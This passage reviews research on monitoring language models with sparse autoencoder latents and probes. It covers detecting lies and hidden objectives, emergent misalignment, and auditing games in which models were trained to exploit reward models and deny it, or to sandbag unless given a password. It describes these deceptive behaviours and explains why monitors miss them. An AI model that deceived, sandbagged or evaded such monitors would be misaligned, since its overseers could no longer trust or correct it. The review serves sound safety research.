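The most favourable result comes from OpenAI. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) used a dictionary of about 512,000 latents for GPT-4o, again taking each latent's highest value over the text. Their latent-based probes beat ordinary last-token probes on most of their tasks, which included detecting harassment, violence and factual errors. They didn't test a baseline that learns which tokens to weight, so part of the advantage may come from using more of the text.

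Probes worked best with about 1,000 latents, whatever the amount of training data. With the most data, 10 latents were competitive for detecting harassment, so some concepts that matter for monitoring are fairly concentrated in a few latents. Latent-based probes transferred worse than ordinary ones in two of four tests on text that differed from the training data, such as other languages after training on English.

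Smith and colleagues studied a single concept, harmful requests, which an ordinary linear probe detected almost perfectly. No single latent could separate harmful from harmless requests, even in the 4,046 training examples. Probes with about 20 latents could, and they also did well on similar test examples, but they were clearly worse on new datasets and jailbreaks. Training the dictionary further on chats closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe.

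Latents helped clean the data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests was a question mark detector, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions. Smith and colleagues then removed such differences between the sets, which presumably made the linear probe more reliable too.

They suggest that the model may have no compact concept of harmful intent, or that the dictionary may have failed to learn one. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that such experiments don't really test dictionaries. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not make sparse probes transfer better, because relying on fewer concepts doesn't guarantee better transfer. Neel Nanda, one of Smith's co-authors, replied that people need to detect harmful intent, so the gap still counts against SAEs. Under either view, no single latent was good enough to use as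 an alarm.

This gap also appears outside language. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe predicts one kind of measurement error in a physics model with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single latent passes the paper's checks for that task.

### What equal scores mean

Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on a whole dictionary instead of a few chosen latents, and most of the gap disappeared. They compared probes on activations from one layer of Gemma 2 27B with probes on the values of 131,072 latents at the same layer. In the first comparison, they trained logistic probes on 1,000 examples from a separate collection of lies. In the second, they trained and tested within each test set, reading the activation after asking the model whether its last response was deceptive. The table gives AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

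| Test set | Other lies: activation | Other lies: latents | Same test set: activation | Same test set: latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Hiding the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answers in harmful contexts | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

When the training lies came from elsewhere, both probes were near or below chance on three of the four test sets, so their scores are similar mostly because both failed. The last two columns are more informative because the probes often worked there, and their scores differ by at most 0.03. The study covers one layer and includes no significance tests, so differences this small may be noise.

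The dictionary thus seems to have kept most of the information about deception that a linear probe could use. The decoder equation shows how this can happen even when every single latent is a poor detector. For a probe direction w, decoder directions d_j and a constant offset b:

```
w · x̂ = Σ z_j (w · d_j) + w · b
```

Any linear readout of the reconstruction is therefore a weighted sum of latent values. If the reconstruction contains the signal, a probe on all the latents can in principle find it, even if it is spread across many of them. But the probe's weights were learned from labelled examples of lies. Someone reading the latents one at a time has no such weights, so equal scores here don't mean that a watch list would have caught anything.

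### Groups of latents linked to concealment

Two studies looked for the latents themselves. In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) used transcoders, sparse dictionaries that reproduce the output of part of a model rather than its input. They told Qwen3-4B to keep a word secret, then asked for it. They traced connections from words such as "hidden" and "confidential" and found 112 latents that could change whether the model revealed the secret word. Ten of these appeared in 55–95% of the prompts.

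Weakening those ten latents made the model reveal the word in every case where it had concealed it. Strengthening them made it conceal the word in only 21% of the cases where it had revealed it, and made it reveal the word in half of the cases where it had concealed it. So this kind of secrecy involves many latents but depends on a few that recur. However, Lim and colleagues selected the latents by hand, and the prompts openly mention secrecy. A model hiding its own objective might not activate any of these latents.

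An independent researcher examined a case closer to a hidden objective, a model that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained to exploit reward models and deny doing so. The released training data include 3,573 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, but one conceals the objective and the other reveals it. The researcher averaged the model's activations over each answer, encoded the average with a public dictionary of 65,536 latents, and compared the concealing answers with the revealing ones.

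Forty-three latents differed significantly after a Bonferroni correction, which required a p-value below about 7.6 × 10⁻⁷. That count may not be exact, because one of the five latents listed as passing has a p-value of 4.5 × 10⁻⁶, above that limit.

The individual differences are small. The published code uses a t-test for independent samples, and under that test the p-values of the four listed latents that pass imply differences of about 0.12 to 0.27 standard deviations. These differences are similar to the 0.3 in the worked example and, as in that example, became visible only over thousands of answers. If all 43 latents were independent and each differed by 0.15 standard deviations, their correctly weighted sum would differ by about one standard deviation, which is too little for a reliable alarm on one answer.

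The researcher ran the same answers through the original Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, without the added training, and the results suggest that many of the differences come from wording. One latent's difference was almost zero in the original, which suggests that training introduced it. Another, which tends to fire on praise such as "That's an excellent question", already showed half of its difference in the original. A third, which replicated across runs but didn't pass the correction, showed a larger difference in the original than in the trained model. A latent that responds to evasive phrases can help an auditor, but it would also fire on a harmless model that used them.

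The effect disappeared when the researcher averaged over whole conversations instead of answers. The two conversations in each pair differ only in the final answer, so most of each average comes from identical text. If the answer makes up a tenth of the tokens, the difference shrinks to about a tenth of its size, and some latents may fall below their thresholds. The t-test also ignored the pairing, so variation between prompts counted as noise. A pooled score therefore depends on choosing the right tokens as well as the right latents.

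On a separate dataset, the same latents showed no difference between answers that exploit reward models and answers that don't. They seem to track how the model talks when it denies the objective, and might not activate when it pursues the objective.

### Choosing between single latents, pooled scores and dense probes

The amount of labelled data largely determines which monitor an auditor can build:

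| Monitor | Labelled examples needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm on single latents | None to set up, some positives to measure misses | Misses a concept that no single latent carries |
| Pooled score, latents chosen by their labels | None to set up, some positives to measure misses | Depends on the labels and on guessing the right group |
| Pooled score, latents and weights fitted to data | Perhaps hundreds of positives for a thin signal | May select irrelevant latents |
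| Linear probe on the full activation | A few positives for a strong signal, more for a thin one, and many negatives | Someone has to name the concept and supply examples |

The worked example shows why fitting a pooled score can take so many examples. Suppose the auditor has 10 positive examples and practically unlimited negatives, and keeps the 100 latents whose averages differ most between the two. Only about one of the 100 latents that carry the signal would be selected, because many of the other 65,436 would differ more by chance. Finding half of the 100 would take about 126 positives. A linear probe has only a few thousand inputs to weight, so this problem affects it less, but it would also have trouble learning such a weak signal from ten examples.

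Stronger signals need much less data. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained several kinds of probe on 1 to 10 positive examples of spam or dishonest answers. Using 1,750 negatives for spam or 340 for dishonesty, rather than as many negatives as positives, raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by about 0.05. Doubling the positives with examples generated by a language model helped about as much as doubling them with real ones. However, spam is an easy concept, and the extra negatives gave no clear benefit when spam probes trained on emails were tested on text messages.

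Training on more examples of the same kind may not fix poor transfer. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes on role-played deception and tested them on reports about insider trading. Instead of latents, they used principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. A probe on the full activation had an AUROC of 0.706. Restricting it to about 15 components, chosen with labelled examples from the new task, raised this to 0.929. Ranking components by their importance on the role-play data didn't help, so directions that work well on the auditor's own examples may be the wrong ones for the real case.

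A language model chose 19 components from their descriptions, without seeing examples from the new task, and these reached an AUROC of 0.881. On a second task, in which a model deliberately underperforms, the language model's choice raised AUROC only from 0.606 to 0.662, although a better choice could have reached 0.832. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly had a language model rank eight latents by relevance, and dropping the lower-ranked ones improved transfer by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks.

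Marks considers dictionaries a fair test of interpretability when a human or machine judges which latents count. Auditors with no examples of the objective have to rely on such judgement. Those who have a suitable model organism can generate positive examples from it and train a linear probe, but the probe then has to transfer from the planted objective to the unknown one.

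## Whether latents labelled deception, goals or planning fire when they should

An auditor with no examples of a hidden objective has to choose latents by their labels. That works only if a latent labelled "deception" is active when the model deceives someone. In one small study, several latents with such labels were inactive while the model lied outright. But researchers have also found latents that control broad misbehaviour, and others that represent a rhyme before the model writes the line.

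### What the strongest examples leave out

The texts used to label a latent can show how many of its firings fit a concept, but not how often it fires when the concept is present, because they leave out the cases where it should have fired and didn't.

Suppose 10,000 texts in a million involve deception, and a latent fires on 500 of those and on nothing else. The label "deception" looks perfect if we check only the texts where the latent fires, but the latent misses 95% of the cases. Adding a random sample of texts where it doesn't fire barely helps, since only about one in 100 would involve deception.

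In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often latents fail to fire when they should, without using labels. For each latent, they gave a language model 15 short passages on which the latent fires and asked for ten similar new ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires.

In a million-latent dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the tested latents had labels that scored at least 0.9 on an automated test. Of these, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth. The quality of the new passages doesn't explain the misses. Human judges who didn't know where each passage came from rated 79% of the missed passages "indistinguishable" from the latent's real examples, compared with 83% of the passages on which the latent fired.

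Most well-labelled latents passed this test. However, average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. It was also lower in dictionaries with a lower L0. Absorption is one known cause of low sensitivity, but Matryoshka dictionaries, which are designed to reduce absorption, also became less sensitive as they got wider.

These scores are probably higher than an auditor should expect in practice. The new passages imitate examples the latent already fires on. If all the examples for a "deception" latent came from crime novels, the test would use more crime fiction, and would not show whether the latent fires when a model misreports its own test results. Tian and colleagues also excluded latents that fired too rarely to supply 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and those that often stopped firing when the passages were shortened. These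 filters removed 79% of latents in the million-latent dictionaries. A latent for a hidden objective could easily be among them, since it might fire rarely or depend on a long context.

In early trials, they also gave the language model an automated label along with the examples. The new passages then activated the latent less often, which they attribute to labels sometimes being too general. An auditor who reads only the label would therefore tend to expect the latent to fire in more situations than it does.

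### Latents that stayed silent during lies

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested deception latents on lies that are easy to recognize. They adapted a party game in which players belong to secret factions. The model receives a transcript of five finished rounds and learns that it is the hidden leader of the Fascist faction. Other players then ask it directly which side it is on. If it tells the truth, it will probably lose. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them.

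All 38 models tested lied at least once. The number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30, so the results are weak evidence of how often each model lies. Grok 3, for example, lied in only 2 of 10 trials. The prompt also included an instruction to play "ruthlessly to win", so the results don't show that models would lie without such pressure.

DeLeeuw and colleagues tested whether a monitor would have detected lying. They searched the labels of a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,000 latents for words such as "deception" and "manipulation", then checked the matching latents on transcripts containing lies. Latents labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive on most of these transcripts. Only a latent for secrecy in interactions fired reliably. Since the game involves secret roles,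 that latent might fire just as readily on an honest answer.

The deception latents may not have fired because their labels are wrong, or too broad for latents that respond only to certain kinds of deception. More specific latents may have absorbed the general ones. The model may also not represent a bluff in a game as deception, in which case the latents should not have fired. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Even without a reliable deception latent, a dictionary can contain the information, as it did in Moustafa and colleagues' tests.

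DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried to stop the lies by steering, which means raising or lowering a latent's influence while the model runs. They adjusted more than 100 latents related to deception in Llama 3.3 70B, and turning them down one at a time never produced an honest answer. The same tool could stop the model from mentioning bananas, so it worked for at least some concepts. Suppressing three latents at once occasionally prevented a lie, but the answers became badly incoherent. Steering one latent, for people falling for trickery, could make the model lie on prompts where it otherwise didn't.

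The failure of suppression to stop a lie adds less evidence than it seems to. Setting an already inactive latent to zero changes nothing, so the result may only show again that the latent was inactive.

Latents did separate responses in a second task, in which a simulated stockbroker could trade on inside information. DeLeeuw and colleagues ran 149 prompts and sorted the responses by whether the model made the trade, found it without making it, or did neither, which they counted as refusal. When they plotted the latent values without using any labels, trades and refusals formed visibly different groups with both dictionaries they used.

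The latents that differed most between the groups concerned quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. A response that places an order contains different material from a refusal, so the apparent success of pooled latents may reflect only what the responses are about. The task also sorted responses by whether the model traded, and a model can trade on inside information without lying about it.

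DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They had no paid computing resources and lost some of their records when a hosting service closed. Their study is still a useful warning, because a monitor built from the latents with obviously relevant labels would have missed lies that any reader of the transcript could see.

### Reasoning latents that respond to a few words

A latent can also fire for the wrong reason. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested the kind of latents that earlier papers had interpreted as representing reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of a model, a layer and a collection of reasoning texts, they picked the 100 latents whose values differed most between the reasoning texts and ordinary web text.

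Next, they found the tokens that activated each latent most strongly and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. A latent that detects reasoning shouldn't fire because of three stray tokens such as "wait". Yet 45% to 90% of the candidate latents, depending on the configuration, became significantly more active.

That range includes small effects. Ma and colleagues counted a latent if inserting the words raised its average by at least 0.2 standard deviations, and they used the strongest result from several ways of inserting them, which makes a positive result more likely. With a stricter limit of 0.8 standard deviations, which counts only large effects, the range was lower, at 23% to 66% in the 14 configurations that cover their main models.

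Ma and colleagues used a language model to look for counterexamples to 248 of the latents that passed this test. For each latent, the model generated a hypothesis about what the latent detected, then wrote texts that contained that pattern but no reasoning. It also paraphrased the reasoning texts that activated the latent most, keeping their meaning. The search ran for up to ten rounds, or until it had produced three counterexamples of each type. All 248 latents failed. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given", and barely activated when the same reasoning was worded differently.

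This standard is demanding, because a language model with ten rounds to search might also find a few exceptions for a latent that everyone agrees is good. An auditor who copies the procedure should therefore run it on some undisputed latents for comparison. Ma and colleagues also point out that reasoning might be spread over many latents, or that one latent might respond to both the phrase and the reasoning. But their results show that a large difference in a latent's activation between two collections of text isn't enough to justify a label like "reasoning". The same would apply to a "deception" latent found by comparing lies with honest answers.

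### Why sparsity favours a simple cue

Ma and colleagues suggest why dictionaries might pick up such cues. Suppose every reasoning text shares one cue, such as the word "wait", while the rest of the reasoning varies from text to text. In their simplified model, the cue has strength a along one direction, and the varied part has typical total strength b, spread evenly at random over m other directions. The dictionary has a perfect latent for each direction and uses an L1 penalty with weight λ.

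Since an L1 penalty takes λ/2 off every value, the cue keeps a − λ/2. The varied part has a strength of only about b/√m in each direction, so most of it falls below the cut-off of λ/2:

```
squared length kept from the varied part  ≤  b² · √(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u
where u = λ√m / (2b)
```

For example, let a and b both be 10, with m = 100 and λ = 4, so the cut-off is 2. The cue keeps a value of 8. The other 100 directions together start with the same squared length as the cue, but each has a typical strength of only 1, which is below the cut-off, so together they keep only about 1% of their squared length.

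TopK has a similar effect because it lets only a few latents be active. If the varied part covers 1,000 directions and ten latents may be active, the dictionary keeps at most about 17% of that part's squared length on average. Unlike absorption, this effect doesn't require one concept to be a special case of another.

Lies might fit this description, since they vary a great deal in content but often share stock phrases. A dictionary would then have a clear latent for "to be perfectly honest" and only scattered traces of the rest. But the argument assumes that the texts have only the cue in common. If the model has a separate direction for deception that is present whenever it lies, sparsity would favour that direction just as it favours the cue. The calculation therefore can't settle whether a good deception latent exists, but it explains why a latent can separate two collections of text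 very well and still miss lies that lack the usual wording.

### Persona latents in misaligned models

The most encouraging evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more broadly. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on incorrect advice about subjects such as car maintenance. The resulting model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

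The researchers looked for the cause of the misbehaviour with a dictionary of 2.1 million latents, trained on GPT-4o's pre-training data. They ran the original and retrained models on 44 test prompts and ranked the latents by how much their average value rose after retraining. They then steered with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. They interpreted the latents only after this selection, using the examples that activated each one most strongly.

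The strongest latent, latent 10, fires on speech by morally questionable characters and on role-play jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" latent. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the retrained models behave better. Its average rise in activation perfectly separated the aligned from the misaligned models in their main comparison.

Latent 10 also became more active before misalignment appeared in the models' answers. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data, its activity rose substantially with only 5% bad data, while misaligned answers appeared only when the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. In a separate experiment, the latent became more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, although that model scored 0% on the main misalignment test.

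Labels contributed little to this success. Most of the other nine latents were about sarcasm or fiction, with labels such as "understatement" and "scathing review". None of the ten labels contained the word "deception", so an alarm built by searching labels for it would have included none of these latents.

Other aspects of the experiment made the latents easier to find. The misbehaviour was already known, frequent and easy to grade. The original model was available for comparison, and the retraining was brief and narrow, so the change stood out. Evil and sarcastic characters are common in pre-training text, so the dictionary was likely to have latents for them. Wang and colleagues call the audit relatively straightforward.

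They also ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, without prompts designed to reveal the misbehaviour. The toxic persona latent and three sarcastic persona latents were still among the top 100. An auditor could read 100 labels, but would still have to recognize that sarcasm was a warning sign. Testing whether the latents caused the misbehaviour also required knowing what the misbehaviour was.

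The finding extends to other models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, compared four open-weight models before and after similar training. Latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation became more active, and steering aligned models with single latents produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. Latents related to safety and the assistant's identity became less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* likewise found that some of the latents whose activity fell most in GPT-4o helped cause aligned behaviour. A monitor that flags only increases in latent activity would miss these decreases.

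### A causal latent with a misleading label

A latent whose activity changes a lot doesn't necessarily cause the behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore ranked latents by their estimated effect on the model's answers. They took prompts to which a model sometimes gave a bad answer and sometimes an acceptable one. For each latent, they estimated how much less likely each answer would become if the activation's component along the latent's direction were set to its usual level:

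```
estimated effect = −(g · d) × ((x − x̄) · d)
```

Here d is the latent's decoder direction, x is the activation, x̄ is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to x. The estimate is large when the activation is unusually far along a direction that makes the answer more likely. Subtracting the effect on the acceptable answer from the effect on the bad one cancels much of what the two effects have in common.

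This ranking found more latents that could steer the behaviour than a ranking by change in activity did. It also needs only one model, so it suits an auditor who has no earlier version for comparison. But the auditor must already have examples of the bad behaviour.

The same latent ranked first in two cases, one involving broad misalignment and the other excessive agreement with users' beliefs. It was also the strongest latent for steering towards either behaviour. A language model had summarized the examples that activated it most strongly as long political arguments and emotionally charged public commentary. But when Dupre la Tour and Mossing amplified it, the steered model gave aggressive and incendiary answers, so they named it "provocative". An auditor who had only that summary would probably have skipped the latent.

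### Finding a planned rhyme

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found evidence of planning in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million latents across all of the model's layers. In one example, the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it" and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

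Those latents could have been a side effect, so Lindsey and colleagues tested what happened when they changed them. Suppressing "rabbit" made the model more likely to end the line with "habit" and changed the words before it. Steering towards another word, "green", affected the ending only when they did it at the line break. Across 25 random poems, inserting the latents for "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. They had settled on the labels before these experiments, so they couldn't adjust an interpretation to fit the outcome.

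*What’s the plan?* (2026) compares rhyme planning in several language models and describes planning circuits similar to Haiku's.

The plan was easy to recognize because it was a single word that appeared in the output a few tokens later. Lindsey and colleagues could start from "rabbit" and trace its causes backwards. An auditor looking for a hidden objective usually has no such starting point.

The latents in the rhyme example also represented particular words rather than planning in general. The evidence of a plan was that the "rabbit" latent was active at a line break, although nothing in the text there mentioned rabbits. An auditor searching for a latent labelled "planning" could therefore miss a plan that showed up as an ordinary concept in an unexpected place.

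Lindsey and colleagues found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. In the other poems, they couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned its rhymes or the dictionary had failed to capture the plans.

### Checking a label before relying on it

Steering with a latent doesn't show that the latent fires when it should. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) trained dictionaries on a toy model with known features and matched each feature to the latent with the most similar direction, ignoring its sign. In a well-trained dictionary, 2 of the 22 matched latents never fired when their feature was present, compared with 17 of 22 in a poorly trained one. Some of the latents that never fired matched their feature's direction almost perfectly.

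One reason a latent can steer a feature that it can't detect is that two features may point in opposite directions. A latent along that line fires for one feature and never for the other, but moving the activation along the line can strengthen either. In a small test on GPT-2, one of seven matched latents had no effect when removed, so the problem may also occur in real models.

An auditor who wants to use a latent as an alarm should therefore test its firing first and its effects last.

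1. **Try new examples.** Write down what the latent should detect, then collect cases from situations like the ones under audit. For "deception", these might include false progress reports and concealed mistakes as well as fictional lies. Record the share on which the latent fires, separately for each kind of case. Ten hits out of ten are still compatible with a true rate as low as 74%, at 95% confidence, and 30 out of 30 with a rate as low as 90%.

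2. **Look for counterexamples.** Run the latent on honest answers to the same prompts, and on texts that discuss deception without deceiving anyone. Insert the latent's favourite words into harmless text, and paraphrase its strongest examples without those words. If it follows the words, relabel it accordingly. It may still be useful as a clue, but the auditor should expect it to miss lies worded in other ways.

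3. **Suppress and amplify the latent.** Predict the effect in advance, then suppress the latent on examples where it fires and amplify it on ordinary ones. Use random latents for comparison, and check that the answers remain coherent. An expected change in behaviour supports the claim that the model uses what the latent represents. If nothing changes, the latent may still work as an alarm, since it can reliably accompany a behaviour without causing it, but that link could break in a new setting. A latent that steers the model well but failed the first check should stay off the watch list.

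## What audits of models with planted objectives found

Auditing games test whether an auditor who starts out knowing nothing about a model's objective can find it, which tests of single latents can't show. One group plants an objective or behaviour in a model, and another group tries to identify it without being told what it is. Dictionaries have helped in some of these games, but in the broadest comparison so far, an AI auditor did little better with one than without. Failures often had causes other than a missing latent. In several cases a relevant latent fired, but it ranked too low, had an unhelpful label, or gave the auditor a lead that didn't help.

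### The 2025 game and its replication

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic had four teams of people investigate a model with a hidden objective. Sheshadri and colleagues write in the AuditBench paper that the model had learned about systematic biases of reward models from synthetic documents, and that it exploited these biases and concealed that it did so. They report that three of the four teams found the objective.

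The training data for the dictionary in that game included the synthetic documents. This made the dictionary much more likely to have latents for the biases than one trained on ordinary text, and an outside auditor would rarely have such documents. The biases could also be discovered without the dictionary. When the researchers had the model continue a text about an assistant's strange behaviour, 11.4% of the samples contained information about the biases. If samples are independent, a team that drew ten would have had a 70% chance of seeing at least one that did. The teams' success is therefore good evidence that people can find a planted objective when their tools include a dictionary trained on relevant documents, but weak evidence about how much a dictionary trained on ordinary text would help.

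In their December 2025 replication, Sheshadri and colleagues tested a ready-made dictionary from the company Goodfire. It had been trained on ordinary chats with the unmodified Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The researchers trained Llama on the same documents, which describe 52 biases, and then on pairs of answers to prefer the one that exploited more of these biases. They kept five biases out of the second stage, but the finished model exploited those too. Having the model continue a text about a strange assistant no longer revealed anything.

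Latent 30277 was among the 20 latents with the highest totals on the token that marks the assistant's turn. It fired where the model exploited a bias, such as on needless decimal places, country populations in brackets, film recommendations and encouragement to vote. It also fired on passages in the training documents that described the biases or mentioned the fictional Oxford study said to have discovered them. Sheshadri and colleagues infer that the model had linked its separate habits to the idea of exploiting reward models.

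A blind auditor would have had trouble recognizing this. In the unmodified Llama, latent 30277 fires mainly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms and discussions of technology. It also fires on machine learning text, but a label based on its usual examples would give little hint of an objective. The replication's opening summary calls the latent "related to reinforcement learning", a description more likely to occur to someone who already knew the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues were unsure whether the latent would have led a team to the goal, and they ran no blind game to find out.

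In this case the dictionary had a useful latent that fired and ranked high, but its label was the problem. This fits the evidence that fine-tuning mostly makes existing features active in new situations. An auditor could avoid this problem by checking where each top latent fires in the audited model's own answers. An auditor who saw the same latent fire on decimals, films and voting would have good reason to investigate, whatever its label. It isn't clear how reliable this check would be, because the evidence for latent 30277 consists of examples, with no miss rate.

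In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used several hundred models with known planted behaviours to train a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe what it has learned. When they attached these weights to the replication and asked it 100 general questions, its answers revealed 16 of the 52 biases, compared with 2 without the weights. The model never stated that it was trying to score well with reward models. This may be a limit of the tool, which they had trained to report only one behaviour per model.

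The replicated model may also have only a weak general goal. Sheshadri and colleagues showed it news articles that described a new preference and attributed it either to reward models or to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. The model catered to the preference only slightly more often when it was attributed to reward models, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. In the model that Anthropic trained for the original game, the corresponding difference grew by 11 percentage points during training. If the replicated model mostly learned separate habits rather than a general goal, no dictionary can have a latent that reliably represents that goal.

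### The sandbagging game

A model sandbags when it conceals what it can do, for example by deliberately failing a test of dangerous skills. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute in which a red team prepared five models and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging. Two models, Cedar and Oak, were sandbagging. Cedar imitated a much weaker model on many kinds of task unless the prompt contained a password. Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises in which it could use tools. The other three were harmless, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to draw suspicion.

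After 160 person-hours, the blue team had classified only Oak correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". In a second phase, the team had another 80 hours and could train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer raised its scores so much that the team caught it. The team also cleared one harmless model but no longer suspected Oak, so it finished with two of five right.

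The blue team didn't use dictionaries, because training one for each model would have taken too long. Taylor and colleagues tried them after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging. They ran Goodfire's dictionary, which has 65,536 latents, on Cedar, Oak and the unmodified Llama 3.3 70B from which the red team had made both. They then counted how often each latent was among the ten strongest on 100 ordinary requests. Some of the most frequent were:

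| Model | Latent's label, shortened | Requests out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Llama | Step-by-step mathematical and logical reasoning | 20 |
| Cedar | Explaining a programming error | 100 |
| Cedar | Indonesian and Malay grammatical particles | 81 |
| Cedar | Careful explanation with hedging | 68 |
| Oak | Careful explanation with hedging | 99 |
| Oak | Rejecting the user's request | 60 |

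Taylor and colleagues regard the latents for errors, hedging and refusal as possible weak evidence that a model is knowingly making mistakes or holding back. But the Indonesian latent is a reason for caution, because sandbagging shouldn't make a model represent Indonesian grammar. Fine-tuning probably raised some latents for reasons that have little to do with their labels, and the latent for programming errors could be one of them. One way to check would be to see whether the same latents rise in harmless models fine-tuned from the same Llama. The game's three harmless models came from other original models, and Taylor and colleagues didn't run a dictionary on them, so they can't estimate how many false alarms this method would produce.

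They also searched for latents with relevant labels. Latent 17006, "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information", was more active in Cedar on the evaluation tasks than on ordinary requests. The increase was larger than in the unmodified Llama or in Cedar with its password. But the latent wasn't among the most active ones, so an auditor reading the top of the list would have missed it. Its activity also tracked the amount of sandbagging only weakly. In Cedar, its activity on the evaluation tasks was high only relative to its activity on ordinary requests, which was unusually low. In Oak, the password made no significant difference to it. The blue team couldn't have made most of these comparisons because it had neither the passwords nor the unmodified model.

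The dictionary could also have led an auditor to suspect an innocent model. On the evaluation tasks, the most active latent in the unmodified Llama was labelled as explaining why it cannot fulfil an unethical request, although the model hadn't refused anything. This latent wasn't among the top 20 on ordinary requests, so an auditor could easily have taken it as a sign that the model was holding back specifically on tests. Taylor and colleagues remain "largely divided" on how much dictionaries would have helped the blue team.

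The two sandbaggers seem to have escaped detection for different reasons. In Cedar, linear probes for deception scored higher when the model was sandbagging than when it had the password, so the activations probably contained a relevant signal, but the latent with the most fitting label was too weak to rank. The blue team had seen the high probe scores during the game but didn't trust them enough to act on them. In Oak, the probes scored no higher during sandbagging than with the password. The red team had trained both models directly to imitate a weaker one, and Taylor and colleagues suggest that this may create reflexes without any concept of deliberate underperformance. If that happened in Oak, even a perfect dictionary could not have found such a concept.

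The extra weights that Shenoy and colleagues trained gave some signal on these models too. With the weights attached, the two sandbagging models described some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for other models with planted behaviours. However, the sandbagging models didn't correctly describe what they had learned to do.

### AuditBench

The games involved only a few models, and people can't repeat a blind audit once they know the answer. AuditBench, the 2026 benchmark by Sheshadri and colleagues, uses an AI investigator and 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, with each of 14 behaviours planted in four versions. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in most answers. Others depend on the situation, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. Half of the models learned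 their behaviour from 3,000 example conversations mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and half from 40,000 synthetic documents that describe it. Further training taught all of them not to confess, either by imitating evasive answers (SFT) or by a method that also penalizes confessions (KTO).

The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It can always chat with the model under investigation, and in most runs it also gets one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits its ten predictions. Sheshadri and colleagues ran every combination of model and tool 16 times, for a total of more than 11,000 runs.

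The dictionary tool gives the investigator the labels of the strongest latents on 50 fixed prompts, read at layer 50 with Goodfire's dictionary for the unmodified Llama. It drops tokens whose latents share no theme and latents whose labels describe only syntax or other low-level details, because the raw output is far too long to read. If the prompts averaged 30 tokens, the 50 strongest latents at each token would add up to 75,000 labels. But the tool always uses the same prompts, so the investigator can't test a suspicion by checking which latents fire on a question of its own.

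These are the shares of runs in which one of the ten predictions was right:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

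Sparse dictionaries gave little benefit on any of the four types of model, and the best tools don't use the model's internal state. These tools include text completion, in which the model continues raw text outside the chat format; user sampling, in which it writes the user's next message; and prefilling, in which the investigator writes the beginning of its answer. In the scaffolded versions, another language model generates up to 100 varied inputs and runs them all. Shenoy and colleagues reported 59% for their introspection tool, compared with 53% for the best other tool and 44% for the best tool that reads or changes internal states. Scaffolded text completion has since reached 58.0% in the latest AuditBench results, so the introspection tool may no longer have much of a lead.

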